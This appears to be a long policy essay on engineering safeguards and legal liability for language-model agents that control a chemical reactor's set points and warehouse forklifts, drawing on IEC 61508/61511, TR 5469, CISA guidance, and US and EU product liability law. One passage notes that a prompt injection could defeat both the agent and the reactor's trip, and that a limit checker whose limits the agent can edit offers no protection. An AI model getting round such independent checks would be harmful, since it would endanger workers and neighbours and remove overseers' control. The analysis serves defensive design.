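The cheapest way to improve the trip may be to test it more often. A valve that has jammed open looks like a working one until the reactor overheats or someone checks. In a proof test, staff simulate a high temperature and see whether the valve closes.

If hidden dangerous failures occur at a steady rate λ and staff test every T years, a simple trip has an average PFD of about λT/2, because a failure goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. If staff now test the reactor's trip once a year, a PFD of 0.005 means λ is 0.01 a year, or one dangerous failure in a century. Testing every three months would cut the PFD to 0.00125. With the limit checker, this would just meet the target, giving one runaway in about 11,000 years. Without the checker, staff would have to test every ten days to meet the target, which is hardly practical if the reactor has to stop for each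 test.

The company could also install a second trip. But the same maintenance crew may miscalibrate both thermometers, or the same dirty air supply may jam both valves, so multiplying 0.005 by 0.005 would underestimate the pair's PFD. If one failure in ten affects both trips, the pair has a PFD of about 0.0005, which is ten times better than a single trip but still not good enough for the reactor without a limit checker.

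### Why a very reliable agent still needs a trip

To meet the target with no protection, the agent could make at most one dangerous change in 730 million. Even if its developer believed it was that safe, the company could not rely on this under IEC 61511, because clause 8.2.2 of the 2016 edition forbids engineers to assume that an ordinary control system causes dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years. The clause is older than language-model agents, but an agent that writes set points does part of the control system's job, so the limit should apply to it too.

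Marszal admits that the figure is pessimistic, and says engineers complain about it constantly. It implies that even a very small plant with 100 control loops would have about ten dangerous failures a year, which is more than plants actually see. He defends it partly because staff can usually change an ordinary control loop without the formal review that a change to the trip would need, which makes human mistakes more likely. The figure is also where SIL 1 begins for a function that operates continuously, so a company that claims a lower failure rate is claiming to have a safety-critical controller, and must design, test and maintain it as one.

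In a later episode, Marszal of Kenexis explains that engineers may credit a protection layer inside an ordinary control system, such as the limit checker, with reducing risk by a factor of 10 at most. The checker in the example stops 90% of the bad changes, so it already gets the maximum. Adding more checks of the same kind would earn little extra credit, because at most two items in an accident sequence may run through the ordinary control system, and the agent's bad command is already one. A company that adds a checker, a simulation and an alarm to that system therefore cannot multiply three factors of 10 and claim a thousandfold reduction in risk. The checker must also be independent, tested and secure against tampering, which rules out one whose limits the agent can edit.

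| Arrangement | Dangerous commands reaching the trip per year | PFD needed | Average time between runaways with the existing trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.73 | 0.00014 (SIL 3) | 274 years |
| Agent and limit checker | 0.073 | 0.0014 (SIL 2) | 2,740 years |
| Perfect agent, counted at the permitted minimum | 0.088 | 0.0011 (SIL 2) | 2,280 years |
| Perfect agent and limit checker | 0.0088 | 0.011 (SIL 1) | 22,800 years |

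Even a flawless agent with a limit checker would need a SIL 1 trip, although the existing one would then be enough. The company could also meet the target with the existing trip, the checker and the current agent by letting the agent make only 54 changes a day instead of 200. If its error rate per change stayed the same, it would then make no more than 0.2 dangerous changes a year, which is the most the target allows with that trip and checker.

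The first two rows still depend on the agent's error rate, which does not fit well with the principle that safety must not depend on the agent. Engineers can remove that dependence. A runaway can only happen if the trip has failed, and the existing trip fails dangerously about once in 100 years, so runaways should average no more than one a century however many bad commands the agent sends. To lower that limit to one in 10,000 years, the trip would have to fail dangerously less than once in 88 million hours, which is SIL 3 in the right-hand column of the first table. This approach follows the engineers' view most strictly, but it is expensive, and an agent that set off the trip every week would wear out the valve.

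### Failures that have no failure rate

Some failures are random. Nobody can predict when a particular thermometer will burn out, but records from thousands of them give a failure rate. Other failures are systematic, meaning that somebody built the fault in. If an engineer enters the trip limit as 180 °C instead of 108 °C, the trip will fail every time, however good the hardware is.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition of IEC 61508-1, states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". Engineers instead follow a development process with written specifications, reviews, tests and independent assessment, which becomes stricter at higher SILs. If they meet every requirement, they may claim the target figure. The requirements come from industrial experience and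 judgement, so the PFD of 0.005 is less scientific than it looks. It accounts for hardware failures such as burnt-out thermometers, but assumes that nobody entered 180 by mistake.

An agent's errors are largely systematic. A model may choose its words partly at random, but the same misleading maintenance note can repeatedly lead it to the same wrong temperature. An agent that averages one dangerous change in 100,000 across many situations might make none for a year and then five in one night. The development process doesn't help much either, since nobody can fully specify what a language model should do with every possible maintenance note.

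### The switch at Buncefield

Early on 11 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a petrol tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. The tank's gauge stuck at about 3 a.m. while the petrol kept rising. An independent high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it did not work. The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The people who installed and ran the switch did not understand this, and nobody had fitted the padlock.

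Petrol ran down the side of the tank and formed a huge cloud of vapour, which exploded just after 6 a.m. More than 40 people were hurt. Nobody died, largely because it was a Sunday. The gauge had stuck 14 times in the previous three and a half months, so staff had plenty of warning about the first layer of protection, but they did not know that the second was missing. In 2010 an English court fined five companies, including the switch's manufacturer and its installer.

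On paper, the Buncefield depot had two independent layers of protection. The λT/2 formula would have given the switch a low probability of failure on demand, because the formula assumes that every test finds every fault and leaves the device working. In fact, the arrangement for testing the switch disabled it. A limit checker that works well may increase this danger. With the checker in place, the reactor's trip has to act only about once in 14 years, so staff who test it carelessly may not discover their mistake for a long time.

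An attacker can also disable an independent device. In 2017 hackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to reprogram them. Marszal notes that the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires a security assessment of the trip. If the agent runs on a computer that can send changes to the trip's controller, a prompt injection could defeat both the agent and the trip, and the engineer's calculation, which multiplies their failure rates, would no longer hold.

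### Where the standards place a language model

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above, but it contains very little else about AI. ISO and IEC published a fuller treatment, the technical report TR 5469, in January 2024. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report gives an example of a two-part classification, in which one part, the usage level, describes what the AI does.

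| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make its decisions | A model decides when to cut the feed |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no decisions for it | A model looks for signs that the trip valve is sticking |
| B1, B2 | Only helps engineers develop the safety system | A model drafts the trip's program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An agent changes the temperature set point |
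| D | No effect on safety, because engineers have separated it and controlled its behaviour | An agent writes shift reports from copied data |

The set-point agent fits level C almost exactly, because TR 5469's example of that level is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act.

The technology class describes how well engineers can check the AI. They can develop class I technology under the existing safety standards. Class II requires additional methods, which exist. For class III, nobody knew of adequate methods when the report came out. The report says deep learning models are likely to be class II or III. A general-purpose language model surely belongs in class III for now, because no one can fully specify or inspect it.

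This is a problem for the company because the report gives no adequate method for class III technology at levels A to C, even though the agent is outside the safety function and the reactor has a trip. At level D, engineers may use the existing methods for any class.

The company has two options. It can treat the agent as part of the ordinary control system under IEC 61511, which lets engineers count the system's failures as causes of accidents without requiring anyone to develop it to a safety standard. They have always dealt with unreliable controllers this way, but it requires a credible estimate of how often the agent errs. Alternatively, the company can make the limit checker so strict that no permitted combination of set points can overheat the reactor. The company then has a good case for assigning the agent level D, provided the checker is reliable enough. This is the better choice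 where the chemistry allows it, although such strict limits may leave the agent little to optimise.

In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Peter Ladkin (2024) argues that TR 5469 starts from a wrong description of AI. TR 5469 describes an AI system as a model that stores knowledge and an algorithm that consults it, for instance to make a prediction. The algorithm can then be ordinary software that engineers check in the usual way. Ladkin's counterexample is an experimental NASA fighter aircraft in which a neural network adjusted the flight controls. The network sent commands instead of answering questions, and a wrong command could crash the aircraft. He concludes that engineers must put any safety function between the network and the equipment it moves.

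Ladkin says his paper is not about language models, but his criticism easily extends to an agent that sets temperatures, because such an agent is much more like the aircraft's network than like a reference book. Still, he criticizes the description more than the advice. TR 5469 also covers conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and it includes a section on supervising an AI system with fixed constraints, which is roughly what a limit checker does.

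The third edition of IEC 61508 will use the same classes. The final vote on the first part closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC's 2026 record of the project lists that part as still in development. *Standards Development*, from the 61508 Association, a British industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, though it also misdates an earlier draft. Under the 2025 draft of the first part, the standard applies to class I software, and to class II software if engineers also meet the requirements of another document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note, which allows engineers to assign a SIL to the hardware that runs it. The third part covers software, and BSI, the British standards body, put its draft scope out for comment. That scope differs from the first part's draft because it contains a garbled sentence that seems to apply the standard to both class II and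 class III.

TS 22440 is not ready either. ISO and IEC planned it in three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. They registered the requirements as a project in May 2024, and the comment period on a draft of the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed in April 2026. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German notice of the project, the requirements will cover AI used in safety systems and also conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, such as a trip on a reactor that an agent runs. The coverage of conventional functions may be the most useful to a deployer.

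AI suppliers have a good deal of influence over these documents. In a talk to safety engineers, Lundteigen (2024), a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, observed that leadership of the committees had passed from consultants to large companies. Nvidia led the work on TR 5469, and Siemens and Nvidia led that on IEC 61508. The treatment of class III suggests that the standards are not lax, but the suppliers' influence is a reason to watch what happens to that class in later editions.

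### What nine security agencies advise

The joint guidance on operational technology that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 is close to the engineers' view. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings, because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can make up plausible answers.

The guidance does not explain whether changing a temperature is a safety decision. That depends mostly on what else protects the reactor. If the reactor has a good trip, a wrong set point usually causes only a shutdown. Without one, every change the agent makes is a safety decision, whatever the company calls it. The guidance does clearly rule out letting the model decide when to trip the reactor or whether to bypass the trip.

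The agencies are cautious about other kinds of control but do not object outright. They want companies to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. They also want companies to consider whether established technology would do the job, to cover the AI system's failures in their safety procedures, and to set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to a person.

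If the company disconnects the agent just after it has set the reactor temperature too high, the controller will hold that temperature. The fallback therefore has to restore a safe set point as well as remove the agent.

The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the plant network for AI to analyse, without giving the AI lasting access to the network. An agent that advises operators can work this way, but one that makes 200 set-point changes a day needs that access. A company that grants it departs from the preferred design and ought to have a reason. The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies state that it imposes no requirements.

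### Driverless forklifts

In the warehouse, the relevant standard is ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks and their systems. It requires a truck to detect people in its path and stop before it hits them. The detection function must reach performance level d, a grade on a different scale that roughly matches SIL 2 in the right-hand column of the first table. At the lower end of that grade, the function may fail dangerously once in a million hours. At that rate, fifty forklifts that each run 6,000 hours a year would together have one such failure about every three years. The failure would hurt someone only if a person stepped in front of the affected truck before anyone noticed the fault.

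The standard also sets requirements for the site, which an agent can undermine by its choice of route. Trucks normally need half a metre of clearance on each side so that they do not crush someone against a rack. Where there is less room, the company has to treat the area as a hazard zone and take further precautions, such as lower speeds. An agent that sends forklifts through a gap between stacked pallets to avoid a traffic jam may be using a route that nobody has assessed.

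The scanner has blind spots too. It usually sweeps a flat plane near the floor, so it can miss a worker on a ladder or a load that sticks out higher up. In tight spaces, a truck often switches to a smaller detection area because it would otherwise stop at every shelf. If the fleet software triggers that switch, an agent that controls the software can shrink the protected area by mistake. Engineers should leave the switching to safety equipment that the agent cannot access.

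A list of approved routes would deal with much of this. It would also help with the paperwork, because ISO's technical report on machine learning in machinery (2021) applies only to systems designed to act within specific limits. That arguably includes an agent that chooses among approved routes, but probably not one that is allowed to invent its own.

### Harm below the trip's limits

A trip set at 110 °C does nothing at 95 °C, where a good deal can still go wrong. Suppose the agent saves energy by running the reactor slightly cool, and the plastic comes out brittle. Months later, a pipe made from it bursts in a hospital. The trip was working properly, but the temperature never came near the limit.

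Slow damage to the plant is worse, because it can make the trip ineffective. Suppose the reactor vessel's designers allowed for 20,000 large temperature swings over its life. If 20 of the agent's 200 daily changes each cause a large swing, the vessel will reach that number in less than three years. The steel may then crack. The engineers chose the trip's limit for a sound vessel, and a cracked one can burst at a pressure that the trip permits.

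Functional safety engineers can extend their method, which does not rely on the agent's judgement, to some of these cases. IEC 61508 is mainly about protecting people and the environment, but under the 2025 draft companies may also use it for systems that protect equipment or products. For example, an independent analyser could block the release of a batch that fails a strength test. The limit checker could count large temperature swings and return the reactor to conventional control once the count reaches a daily limit.

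But each safeguard requires someone to anticipate the harm and find something to measure. An agent with a goal such as saving energy makes this harder, because it may push the process to the edge of every limit, and no limit constrains the quantities that nobody measures. A human operator who ran the reactor much as it had always run would be less likely to run into those gaps. A company that hands the set points to an agent should therefore open and inspect the vessel sooner than the old schedule requires.

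## The view that the maker should answer for a defective product

When a driverless forklift hits an order picker in a US warehouse, workers' compensation law usually stops her from suing her employer. She can still sue the company that sold both the forklifts and the agent that routes them, if the product was defective. Robert Williams's family did the same after the Ford accident.

A later Michigan case is closer to the warehouse. In July 2015 Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at a car-parts factory in Ionia, was working inside one section of an automated line when a robot from the next section entered and crushed her head. In *Holbrook v. Prodomax*, her husband sued the Canadian company that had integrated the line, along with robot makers. He argued that the robot should never have been able to enter the section where she was working. That argument is about layout and interlocks,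 so it doesn't require explaining how the robot chose its movements. An order picker could similarly argue that a forklift should never have been able to reach her at speed, whatever route the agent chose.

Supporters of product liability would look at the product first even if she could sue her employer.

### The case for examining the product

A court may never learn why a language model sent a bad command. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, argues that it doesn't need to, because it can ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Economists of law call this party the cheapest cost avoider. She compares AI with medicines, whose makers keep learning about side effects after the drugs go on sale and many more people take them. A developer or integrator can likewise collect reports from every site that uses its agent, while a deployer sees mainly its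 own accidents. Lawsuits also reveal information about new risks before regulators know enough to write good rules.

The number of sites also affects whether a safety measure is worth its cost. With a limit checker in place, the reactor's agent still causes an expected loss of $18,250 a year. Suppose the developer could halve the model's dangerous errors by spending $1 million a year on training. No chemical company would pay that to prevent $9,125 of harm a year at one reactor, but the spending is worthwhile once the model runs 110 such reactors. Sharkey makes a similar point about self-driving cars, since a better design might reduce each car's risk only slightly but do so across a whole fleet.

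Sharkey answers two critics who prefer negligence. Ryan Abbott worries that strict liability would discourage useful automation, and she replies that product liability gives makers a reason to take care. Bryan Choi wants courts to judge AI developers as professionals, much as they judge doctors, because he thinks a focus on the product draws attention away from the people who built it. Sharkey points out that a claimant can still use evidence of how developers cleaned their data and tested the model. Her reply to Choi is convincing, but her reply to Abbott does not settle how many useful products the extra cost would keep off the market.

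### Defective designs in US law

If a forklift leaves the factory with a cracked brake disc, its maker is strictly liable for this manufacturing defect, however careful the inspectors were. Most complaints about an AI agent would instead concern its design, because every copy of the model is the same.

To decide whether a product's design is defective, most US courts weigh its risks against its usefulness. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) also requires the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. Suppose an integrator's fleet software lets the agent switch a forklift's scanner to its smaller detection area. Separate safety equipment could control the switching for $300 a truck, or $300,000 for the 1,000 trucks the integrator sells. If that equipment would prevent even one $2 million injury over the life of those trucks,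 the design without it is probably defective.

This test applies the Hand formula to a product, and Sharkey calls it "negligence-inflected". In *Prentis v. Yale* (1984), another forklift case, Michigan's supreme court went further and adopted a pure negligence test for design defects. Hyperdimensional's *How should AI liability work*, a commentary series, published a correction after describing design liability as strict.

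The practical differences are mostly about proof. The order picker needs an expert who can describe a safer design, but she doesn't have to find out which manager ignored a warning. Sometimes she doesn't need the expert's design either, because the malfunction doctrine, which resembles *res ipsa loquitur*, lets a jury infer a defect from the accident itself if the evidence makes other causes unlikely. The doctrine would probably apply if a new forklift drove into someone standing in a clear aisle. Ramakrishnan would extend it to negligence claims about foundation models, the large general models on which companies build agents. A claimant could then take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model had clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect.

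Herbosch would make developers' liability stricter by treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That classification is hard to justify when the developer trained the model exactly as planned. It makes more sense if corrupted data got in by accident, since the model then differs from the one the developer meant to build.

Makers also have to warn about dangers that users may not expect. A developer might tell customers not to let its model control machinery without independent protection. If that warning is clear and reaches the deployer, it can defeat a claim that the developer failed to warn. But the order picker never sees the warning and could do little about it if she did. Under the *Restatement*, a warning does not generally excuse a design that the maker could reasonably have made safer.

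### Whether an agent is a product

US courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, and many AI systems produce little else. In the leading case so far, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had been using the company's chatbots, died by suicide. The company argued that its app was a service. The federal judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, presents the ruling as an extension of earlier decisions on social media.

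The ruling only allowed the case to continue. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). At about the same time, they agreed in principle to settle several similar suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeal court reviewed the judge's reasoning. OpenAI has since argued in another Florida federal case that ChatGPT cannot be a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

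The forklift is easier to classify as a product than a chatbot is, because the order picker's complaint is about a machine that hit her, and a route through a warehouse is not an idea or an expression. If the integrator sold the trucks and the agent as one system, that system is a product whatever courts decide about software sold alone. A Florida trial court has also treated software alone as a product. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), it did so for Lyft's app after a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver.

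The maker's liability still depends on state law, but Congress could settle the matter. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law. It would also treat deployers who substantially modify a system as developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a broader push by senators of both parties to make users as well as makers face civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models.

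### The developer as a component maker

A general-purpose model is usually one component of a plant agent. In most US states, a component's maker is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker played a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective.

Robot makers have benefited from this rule. In *Jones v. W + M Automation* (2006), a New York appeals court rejected a claim by a General Motors worker injured by a robotic loading system. The defendants had supplied parts that were reasonably safe in themselves, and they were not responsible for the system General Motors built around them. If an integrator gave a model access to a forklift's safety settings, the model's developer would make the same argument.

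The *Garcia* ruling suggests where the protection might end. The judge let the claim against Google continue because the mother alleged that Google had contributed technology to the chatbot and provided computing services tailored to the company's needs. Publishing similar technology for anyone to use would not have been enough. A developer that sends engineers to help connect its model to a reactor therefore takes on more legal risk than one that only sells online access to it.

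Sharkey thinks the cheapest-cost-avoider question can settle such disputes, and her main example is *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019). Several manufacturers had supplied equipment such as pumps and turbines without asbestos, and the buyer later added asbestos parts. Six justices of the US Supreme Court held that the equipment makers had to warn about the combination if the equipment needed such parts. The other three thought the makers of the parts were better placed to warn. Sharkey stresses that both sides asked the same question. But they gave opposite answers, so a developer and an integrator may still struggle to predict which of them will pay.

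### The new European directive

In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), EU lawmakers call liability without fault the "sole means" of dealing adequately with the risks of modern production. The directive replaces one from 1985. National governments must put it into their own law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

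Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products that a company first sells or uses in the EU from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December 2026", which left products first sold or used on that day outside both the old rules and the new ones. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May by changing the 9 to an 8. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but an update that substantially modifies a product makes it a new one, so an agent bought in 2025 may come under the new rules. If a government misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, an injured person generally can't enforce it directly against a private company and must rely on existing national law.

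Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the forklift or in a data centre, and AI providers are manufacturers. Some online services count as components, such as one that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge. An agent that regulates the temperature of a reactor does a similar job. Free and open-source software is exempt if the developer supplied it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

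A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, the effects of connected products and any ability to keep learning. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A long list of warnings doesn't make a dangerous product safe. If a product meant to prevent harm, such as a safety trip or a laser scanner, fails to do so, that failure counts towards finding it defective.

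The rules on evidence may help the order picker more than the definition of a defect. If she worked in Rotterdam and could show that her claim was plausible, the court could order the forklift's supplier to hand over relevant evidence, such as its logs, in a form she could understand. The court would presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The supplier doesn't disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, which includes lacking a log that the law requires.
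- An obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary use.

If the technology still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she only has to show that the product was likely defective and that the defect was a likely cause. She does not have to explain how the model works. The supplier can try to rebut each presumption, perhaps by showing that the warehouse's own staff had covered the scanner.

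The maker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available. Some countries may exclude this defence. It looks weak for language models because everyone in the industry knows they make mistakes. A supplier might still argue that a particular defect was undiscoverable.

A maker also remains responsible for software it can still update. If a developer changes a hosted model and the new version overheats reactors, the developer can't defend itself by saying that the model was fine when the customer signed up. Plants often have good reasons to put off software changes until a planned shutdown, but if a chemical company refuses or postpones a safety update to an agent, the developer may no longer be liable for the fault that the update would have fixed. Injured neighbours would then have to rely on a negligence claim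 against the company.

In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 follows the older European rules and leaves it uncertain whether software sold alone is a product. But British workers can also rely on the Employers' Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969, which makes an employer liable when defective equipment it provided injures an employee at work, if the defect was someone else's fault. A British order picker could therefore sue her employer over the manufacturer's mistake.

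### Losses the directive leaves out

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to private property and data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself, damage to property used only for business, and purely financial loss. If the runaway burns a car that a neighbour uses both privately and for deliveries, she can recover its value, but a baker cannot recover the value of a van used only for business, at least under this directive.

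The directive therefore does not cover most of the cost of an industrial accident. Suppose that the wrecked plant and lost production account for $45 million of the $50 million cost of the runaway. The directive covers only the remaining $5 million, even if the agent was plainly defective. The chemical company has to recover the rest through its contracts, its insurance or other national law.

The directive also does not make it easier to prove that a deployer was careless. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have given claimants access to evidence and a presumption of causation in some negligence-type claims, including claims against companies that use high-risk AI. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Someone suing a deployer for negligence must still use ordinary national rules of proof, unless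 the deployer also counts as a manufacturer.

### When a deployer becomes a manufacturer

Many companies probably don't realise how easily a deployer can become a manufacturer. Under the directive, anyone who develops a product for their own use is a manufacturer, even if they never sell it. A chemical company whose engineers connect a general model to its reactor has arguably developed a new product and put it into service. If that product is defective and injures a family living near the plant, the company is liable to them however careful it was.

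A company that buys a finished agent and substantially modifies it can be treated as its maker. Product safety rules determine which modifications are substantial. Where those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the risk or changes the hazard.

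| What the deployer does | EU, under the new directive | US, in most states |
|---|---|---|
| Writes prompts of the kind the supplier expects | Remains a user | Liable only for negligence |
| Retrains the model on plant data | Manufacturer if the change was unforeseen and adds danger | Liable for negligence; the supplier may blame the change |
| Gives an advisory agent control of set points | Probably a manufacturer, unless the supplier planned for it | Liable for negligence; the supplier may blame the change |
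| Builds an agent from a general model for its own plant | Manufacturer | Liable for negligence, because it sells no product |

Prompts are the hardest to classify as ordinary use or modification. Telling an agent to save energy is ordinary use, but telling it to ignore the supplier's temperature limits might change the product's purpose and danger as much as new code would. Courts will have to decide whether changing a prompt can count as modifying the product. It probably can if the prompt is what keeps a reactor within its limits, though a supplier that relied on a prompt for safety would have trouble defending its own design.

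Switching on a mode the supplier built is less likely to count. The buildings company that turns on the autonomous mode in Honeywell's Forge Cognition is using the product roughly as Honeywell foresaw. This gives suppliers a reason to state exactly which uses they assessed, and deployers a reason to ask about them.

### Liability without a defect

Some scholars would sometimes make companies pay even if the agent had no defect. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends strict liability for a subset of AI harms in the US, while possibly easing the rules for technology that is demonstrably safer, such as future driverless cars. The argument for strict liability applies to the careful chemical company whose reactor still runs away once in 2,740 years. It holds that the company benefits from using the agent, so it should pay for the damage instead of leaving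 the cost with the neighbours.

US courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, that remain highly risky even with reasonable care, but they apply the doctrine sparingly. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, and the court refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. The chemical company would argue that ordinary care could have prevented its trip too. A court that did apply the doctrine would more likely do so because the reaction is dangerous than because an agent controls it.

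Weil and colleagues also suggest that courts could extend the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs. The deployer would then answer for its agent's mistakes even if it had chosen and supervised the agent well. The family would still need to show that the agent had acted carelessly, but a court could ask whether any competent human operator would have raised the temperature. If not, the company would pay. This is simpler than asking whether the company should have trusted the model, though it would not help an employee who cannot sue her employer.

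Sharkey no longer seems to expect one approach to cover everything. In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey argue that negligence, product liability, strict liability and new legislation should each govern different uses of AI and different kinds of harm.

### Contracts and insurance

The company that loses in court may not bear the cost in the end. Suppose the order picker's damages are $2 million, and a jury finds her employer 70% responsible, for neglecting the scanners, and the forklifts' supplier 30% responsible. In a US state that divides damages by fault and counts the employer's share, the supplier pays $600,000. In a state that does neither, it may pay the full $2 million. In the EU it would also pay her the full amount, because another party's fault does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

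In the US, a supplier sued by an injured worker usually can't make the employer contribute to the damages, because workers' compensation law protects the employer from the supplier's claim as well as the worker's. But most states let the supplier enforce an indemnity, a written promise by the employer to cover such losses, so suppliers have a strong reason to demand one. A warehouse company that signs one gives up much of the protection that workers' compensation law was meant to provide, and may not realize it until someone is hurt.

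Developers tend to be the best protected, because their standard terms often limit what a business customer can recover to roughly a year's fees. An integrator that pays $40,000 a year for a model and then pays $2 million to the injured order picker might recover only $40,000 from the developer, even if the model was the main problem. The cap doesn't bind the order picker, who never agreed to it, and EU law forbids contracts that limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. Companies can still divide the cost among themselves. The directive lets an integrator waive its claims against a small software firm, because lawmakers wanted such firms to be able to innovate.

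All of this assumes that whoever is held liable can pay. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, drafted by the insurance data company Verisk, to general liability policies. One version excludes bodily injury. An insurer could argue that it applies to a forklift directed by a language model, and a small integrator whose policy has that exclusion might go bankrupt after one serious accident. Weil and colleagues recommend compulsory insurance for some uses of AI. They also note that insurers may be reluctant to provide it because many companies rely on the same few models, so a single flaw could cause accidents at all of them at once.

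### Precautions only the deployer can take

Makers can fairly object that the deployer controls many of the best safeguards. Testing the reactor's trip every three months instead of once a year would cut the expected loss by three-quarters, but the maker cannot carry out those tests. In the warehouse, the deployer cleans the scanners, marks the walkways and decides where to stack the pallets. If the maker paid for every accident, the deployer would have less reason to do these jobs well.

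Product liability does not relieve the deployer of responsibility, however. The family outside the fence can sue both the chemical company for negligence and the maker, and a supplier can charge careless customers more or refuse to serve them. The supplier can also design for foreseeable carelessness. For example, an integrator could make the agent's autonomous mode switch off when the trip is overdue for a test. This would cost very little to add in software, so a US claimant could present it as a reasonable alternative design. The European Parliament and Council also expect manufacturers to allow for machine operators who lose concentration.

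The complaint is much stronger when it comes from the developer of a general model, who may not know that the reactor exists. An integrator that sells a complete system knows what the agent controls, so it is usually the best company to hold responsible for the design.

But a deployer may do the integration itself, leaving no separate integrator to sue. If an order picker is hurt, the model's developer will say that it supplied a sound component to a customer who misused it. In the US, she can claim only workers' compensation unless she can prove a defect in the model or the truck. In the EU, the same deployer would count as a manufacturer.

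## The view that regulation should fix the minimum precautions

Supporters of regulation think the law should operate mainly before anyone is injured, through written minimum precautions and inspectors who check that companies take them. A regulator can order a warehouse company to make its forklifts safer without waiting for an injury, even where an injured order picker would have nobody to sue.

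### What a rule can do that a lawsuit can't

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued that lawsuits work badly against companies that could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a claim. He also argued that safety regulation works badly when companies understand their own risks much better than officials do.

Suppose an uninsured firm worth $5 million runs the reactor. A runaway would still do $50 million of damage, but the firm can lose at most $5 million. The $60,000 limit checker prevents $164,250 of expected loss a year, but only $16,425 of that would have fallen on the firm, so leaving the checker out is cheaper for the firm. This is true of any uninsured firm worth less than about $18 million. Regulation can avoid this problem because an inspector with the power to stop the work can use it regardless of how much the firm could pay.

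Runaways are also so rare that a manager who skips the checker has roughly a 90% chance of never having a runaway in a 30-year career. An inspector, however, could notice the missing checker on the first visit.

Rules also let companies know in advance what precautions they must take. Without them, a company deciding whether to let an agent write set points has to guess what a jury will think years later, probably about a model no longer in use.

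Shavell's point about officials' knowledge is a good reason not to prescribe too much. A rule that a person must approve every change would be easy to write and check, but it would cost this company far more than it saved. Regulators of chemical plants mostly avoid that mistake by prescribing a procedure. The company has to look for hazards, set limits and review changes, but it largely chooses its own safeguards.

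### OSHA's process safety rule

The main US example is *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), a rule issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety. It covers processes that hold more than a set quantity of a listed chemical, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine, or more than 10,000 pounds of most flammable gases and liquids.

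The Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* currently requires the employer to write down safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure, and the consequences of going outside them. A team that includes someone who knows the process must analyse the hazards, including what happens if the controls fail, and update the analysis at least every five years. The employer must also assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators, so it can't leave that job to the agent.

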